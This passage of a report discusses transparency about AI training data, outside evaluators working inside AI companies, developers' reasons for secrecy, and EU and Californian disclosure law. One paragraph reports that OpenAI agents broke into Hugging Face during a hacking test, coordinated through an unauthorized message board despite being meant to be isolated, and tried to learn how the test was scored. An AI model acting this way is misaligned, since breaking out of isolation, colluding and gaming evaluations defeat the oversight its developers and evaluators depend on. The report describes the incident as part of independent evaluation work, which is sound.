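Detectors could do better or worse on closed models than on OLMo. Shi and colleagues found similar patterns in Olmo 3 and two other model families, but all three have public training data, without which nobody could check the results. A user also has to choose the score above which a text counts as training data. Zhang and colleagues found that accurate detection often requires setting this threshold with known examples of the same kind of text, which someone investigating a closed model rarely has.

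### What public data doesn't explain

Finding a sentence in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the model's answer, because the model might have learned the same fact from many differently worded pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat OLMoTrace's results as causes or even as supporting evidence. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they need too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

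Chance in training can matter too. Mao and colleagues ran training with random rewards eight times from the same checkpoint, which scored 13.5%. Four runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others did much worse. All eight shared the same earlier training data, so that data can't explain the difference.

Even with all the data and checkpoints, Mao and colleagues could not say what the model had learned in the successful runs. It may have begun to combine its existing knowledge and skills, or it may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already give. One experiment suggests that the model needs little to improve. When they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, scores in some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

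### Evaluators inside closed companies

Most public evidence about closed models comes from the companies' system cards and from outside testers. Some testers get more access than customers do. CAISI, for example, tested models with their outer safeguards switched off. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

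| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for six METR staff; less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | The organizations publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

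Redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in the period up to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't judge much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. By contrast, anyone who doubts Wu and colleagues' results on Qwen can download the model and repeat the test.

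Yet evaluators inside a company can answer questions that no public release could. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

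METR needed records of what the agents had written and done. If OpenAI had published the model's weights and all its training data, outsiders could have run new agents and perhaps seen similar behaviour. They still couldn't have counted the agents that joined this attack or read what those agents had told one another. The same would be true of a fully open model running on a company's private servers.

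### Does anyone look?

Widder, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone does little to change who holds power in AI. Open models can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but a few large companies still control most of the computing power and other resources needed to build and run it. On this view, publishing trillions of tokens of training data may do little for outside scrutiny if hardly anyone has the skill or equipment to examine them.

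Researchers do examine released materials, and the equipment they need is sometimes within reach. Zhang and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to rerun Olmo 3's post-training. OLMoTrace runs on a single server with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors. Ai2 built OLMoTrace, and some of its researchers worked on *Spurious Rewards*, but the other three studies came from outside Ai2 and relied on what it had released. Zhang and colleagues work at a university in Shenzhen, Shi and colleagues in Australia, and Mao and colleagues mostly at universities in Canada and the United States.

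A few skilled users can also be enough to help everyone else. Once one team finds test questions in a corpus, other researchers can stop relying on that test, even if they could not have searched the corpus themselves.

The objection is stronger if it is about how little power outside researchers have. All of these studies used models with at most 32 billion weights, much smaller than the leading open-weight models, and the researchers can't make a company act on what they find. Wu and colleagues found strong evidence of contamination in one of the most widely used families of open-weight models, but its developer, Alibaba, still doesn't have to show anyone the training data.

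## Why do developers withhold information, and what does the law make them disclose?

The main reasons developers give for keeping parts of their work private are competition, legal liability, the danger of misuse, and the cost of documentation. Each justifies withholding only some kinds of information. For a long time, developers could decide almost entirely for themselves what to disclose. Since August 2025, however, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and a similar Californian law took effect in January 2026.

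### Competition

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason than safety at the time, but that safety would become more important.

Disclosure helps competitors. Meta's list of sources for Llama 1 let other groups imitate the dataset within months, and AMD built much of Instella-MoE's post-training on data that Ai2 and NVIDIA had released. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a reason not to give its rivals that kind of help.

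The competitive argument for secrecy weakens as a model ages. Nobody could build a competitive chatbot today from the comparisons OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, yet they remain private. The argument is also weak for facts that don't help anyone build a model, such as what annotators earned or how far the training data overlaps with test questions. A company might lose customers by reporting that overlap, but only because its scores would look less impressive.

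### Copyright and privacy

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that opening up data and training pipelines can expose a developer to legal claims. These claims can be very large. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that fair use under US copyright law covered training on the books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but not downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library. Anthropic's liability came from how it had obtained the books, which a list of sources can reveal.

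Lawyers have used published lists of training sources in lawsuits against developers. Meta reported in its Llama 1 paper that some of the training text came from Books3, a collection of pirated books, and a group of authors relied on this when they sued the company in July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 later that month without a list of sources. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, but the case shows why a cautious legal department might prefer not to disclose sources. A judge ruled for Meta on the main claim in June 2025, after two years of litigation.

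Secrecy also makes it harder for copyright owners to bring a case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, this is the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which is not binding, advises the court that the questions about training are inadmissible, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data, so the publisher would have struggled to show this even if it were true. Current tools for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text are too unreliable to have helped much.

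Fear of lawsuits explains why a developer doesn't disclose its training data, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the secrecy. If the developer used copyrighted works unlawfully, secrecy denies the owners a remedy. The fear is still partly legitimate, because even a developer that obeyed the law may have to pay for a long defence.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding information, but it applies to less of it. Preference data often includes prompts from real users, who may have typed in medical or financial details. That justifies withholding the conversations, or publishing only those whose users agreed, but not withholding the names of websites or the instructions given to annotators.

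### Misuse

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that for some highly capable models these risks could outweigh the benefits of release. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview did far better than the open-weight GLM-5.2 at building software exploits.

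Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools. They found that most research on misuse at the time had not measured this. The added risk is harder to dismiss for a model that can find and exploit new software flaws than for one that repeats what a search engine would show. But open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by less than a year, so withholding the weights mostly delays the risk. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws.

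This argument applies mainly to the weights of the most capable models, but also to some post-training material, such as tasks that teach a model to break into computers. It doesn't justify withholding the guidelines that tell annotators what a helpful answer looks like, or a list of the websites in the training data, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from either.

### The cost of documentation

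Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also accept that documenting a complex system takes serious effort. That effort is the most convincing objection when developers are asked to record every copyrighted work. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that this information often doesn't exist and can't realistically be obtained. A web page rarely comes with a record of who owns each photograph and paragraph, and only the largest companies could afford to investigate.

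Listing the datasets is much cheaper, and small organizations already do it. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave its highest grades for training-data summaries to Pleias, a French start-up, with the Swiss Apertus project and OpenLLM France close behind. These teams intended to publish from the start, which makes documentation easier than reconstructing an old dataset's history. Cost is an even weaker reason for withholding documents that already exist, such as annotator guidelines.

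The table sets out how well each reason fits the things that developers most often withhold.

| Item | Competition | Copyright or privacy | Misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of data sources | Moderate | Strong for copyright | Weak | Weak |
| Training text | Strong | Strong | Weak for most text | Moderate |
| Training code and settings | Strong | Weak | Moderate for the most capable models | Moderate |
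| Weights | Strong | Disputed | Strong for the most capable models | Weak |
| Preference data | Strong for recent models | Strong if it comes from users | Moderate for harmful prompts | Weak |
| Annotator guidelines and pay | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Overlap with test questions | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

### Open-washing

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "open-washing" for companies that claim credit for being open source while withholding how they trained and tuned their models. They write that a company typically announces a model in a blog post, calls it open, and adds a table of benchmark results it chose itself. The post looks scientific but has not been peer reviewed and lacks the documentation others would need to check it. News outlets often repeat the claim that the model is open, as many did for Llama 2.

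They argue that this harms several groups. If a large company appears to have published everything already, funders see less need to support small projects that actually do. Researchers can't study or modify a model as fully as its label suggests, and the public learns little about how the technology works.

Model weights are very useful even without the rest. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, and a developer can tune it for a language or task that its maker ignored. Weights also help researchers, as the discovery of contamination in Qwen showed.

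Both sides can be right, because they disagree mostly about the name. The benefits of releasing a model's weights are a reason to welcome the release, but not to call it open source. "Open-weight" is accurate, and using that term doesn't make the release less useful. The name matters more when it brings legal advantages, as "open source" does under EU law.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, but exempts some open-source models from some of these rules. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer does not have to release the training data or code, so many releases that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would call open-washing can count as open source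 under the Act.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training and testing | EU AI Office, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | No one has to receive it | Required | Required |
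| Summary of training content | The public | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security measures | Mainly the AI Office | Not required | Required |

Developers of closed models must meet the first four duties, and the fifth if their model poses a systemic risk. The copyright policy must include a way to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that signing the code of practice on how to comply is voluntary, but developers must use the official template for the training summary.

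In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that an exemption in the draft Act would let developers avoid detailed documentation by calling their models open. The final Act kept that exemption, but the public loses less from it than they implied, because the technical documentation goes to regulators rather than the public. The exemption mainly leaves regulators with less information when they examine an exempt model.

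**Licences.** Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or makes large users obtain separate permission. Developers may require credit, and may forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, while Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because of its $20 million threshold. The restrictions in the acceptable-use policy for Apertus 1.5 would have to be proportionate. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for access to the model.

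**Systemic risk.** The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the larger Apertus 1.5 model is under the limit:

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴

Training Olmo 3 32B used about a tenth of the limit. A model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would reach the limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens, fewer than NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Today's fully open models can therefore keep the exemption more easily than the strongest open-weight ones.

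**Models built on other models.** Under the same guidelines, a company that tunes someone else's model usually becomes responsible for it only if the tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Most post-training uses far less. The original developer's summary is supposed to cover both its pretraining and post-training data, but an outside company that adds instruction tuning will often not have to file one.

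### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not these duties.

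Large developers published little before enforcement began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI and Google when they launched GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still not published any summaries to assess. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries across all developers by 7 August, and 80 by early December. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, though new models explain part of it.

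On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies included developers that had not published a summary. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined for that alone.

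The AI Accountability Lab still lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't appear to have one. They include four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM came first in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary, and the lab may have missed some summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab described searching through help pages and finding some documents by accident.

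Many of the published summaries are vague. In August, the lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) explains that developers are supposed to list the top 10% of crawled domain names. It was unclear whether this meant 10% for each type of content or 10% overall, or how to measure the size of a site's content. Even a complete summary would leave out much of the pipeline, because the template has no fields for training code, settings, reward models or annotator guidelines.

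Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a better summary. The lab gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

### Two summaries compared

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. Both date from July 2026 and follow the same template.

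| Subject | Apertus 1.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | 18 large ones named, with licences and a link to the full list | Common Crawl named; others described by type |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | None | Text and images; owners not named |
| Other private data | None | Text and images from "diverse domains" |
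| Crawling | Yes, but no details | ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026; types of site but no particular websites |
| User data | None | Chats and coding sessions from users who allow it or send feedback; employees' use of internal models |
| Synthetic data | Yes, but no details | Made by several types of model, none named |
| Other sources | None | "Acquired physical texts" |
| Opt-outs | Applied to crawls back to 2013, using a list from January 2025 | ClaudeBot follows robots.txt "where appropriate" |

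A photographer could search Apertus's image datasets for a particular picture, but would learn from Anthropic's summary only that the company used more than a billion images, some of them from websites. Neither developer's summary says much about human feedback. Anthropic's mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without saying who made the judgements. Apertus's doesn't mention preference data, although the project has published its preference dataset elsewhere.

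Anthropic's summary adds to what the company had disclosed in its system card for Claude 4. It gives a minimum size for the training text and the dates of the company's crawling, and it lists physical texts as a source. The company probably would not have published this in a standard form without the law.

The Swiss summary has weaknesses too. It marks "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but omits the details that should follow. The data also runs to April 2026, more than a year after the date of the opt-out list, so a website owner who objected between those dates may not be on the list, though the makers of the source datasets may have respected the objection.

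Missing crawler details pulled the Swiss summary's overall transparency score slightly below Anthropic's. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's first assessment of the summary, gave it 100% for its account of public datasets but only 2% for transparency about crawling. Its overall transparency score was 54%, while *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 56% for Anthropic, which got 36% for public datasets. The August result would have misled anyone who looked only at the total, since the Swiss team had identified far more of the data than Anthropic had. By December the tracker gave Apertus B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

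The summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, which sets out the grading method. The Commission is reviewing whether copyright owners get enough information. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission may propose a new law in early 2027.

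### California and other laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, and has no exemption for open-source models. Developers must describe the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of items, and how they cleaned the data. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and when they collected it. Unlike the EU's rules, the law clearly covers many companies that tune an existing model, because it applies to fine-tuning that materially changes a system.

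The law does not require developers to list individual works in their training data summaries. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but could not search the summary for a particular drawing (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not published a ruling by 28 November. California argues that the government has an important interest in public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins its trade-secret claim, other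 states would find it harder to require even general descriptions of training data.

Two better-known state laws concern safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report serious incidents and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit their models' dangerous abilities. A company could comply with both without naming any dataset or explaining how it collected preference data.

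The G7 countries issued a text on AI openness in May 2026, but G7 texts are political commitments and do not require companies to publish anything.
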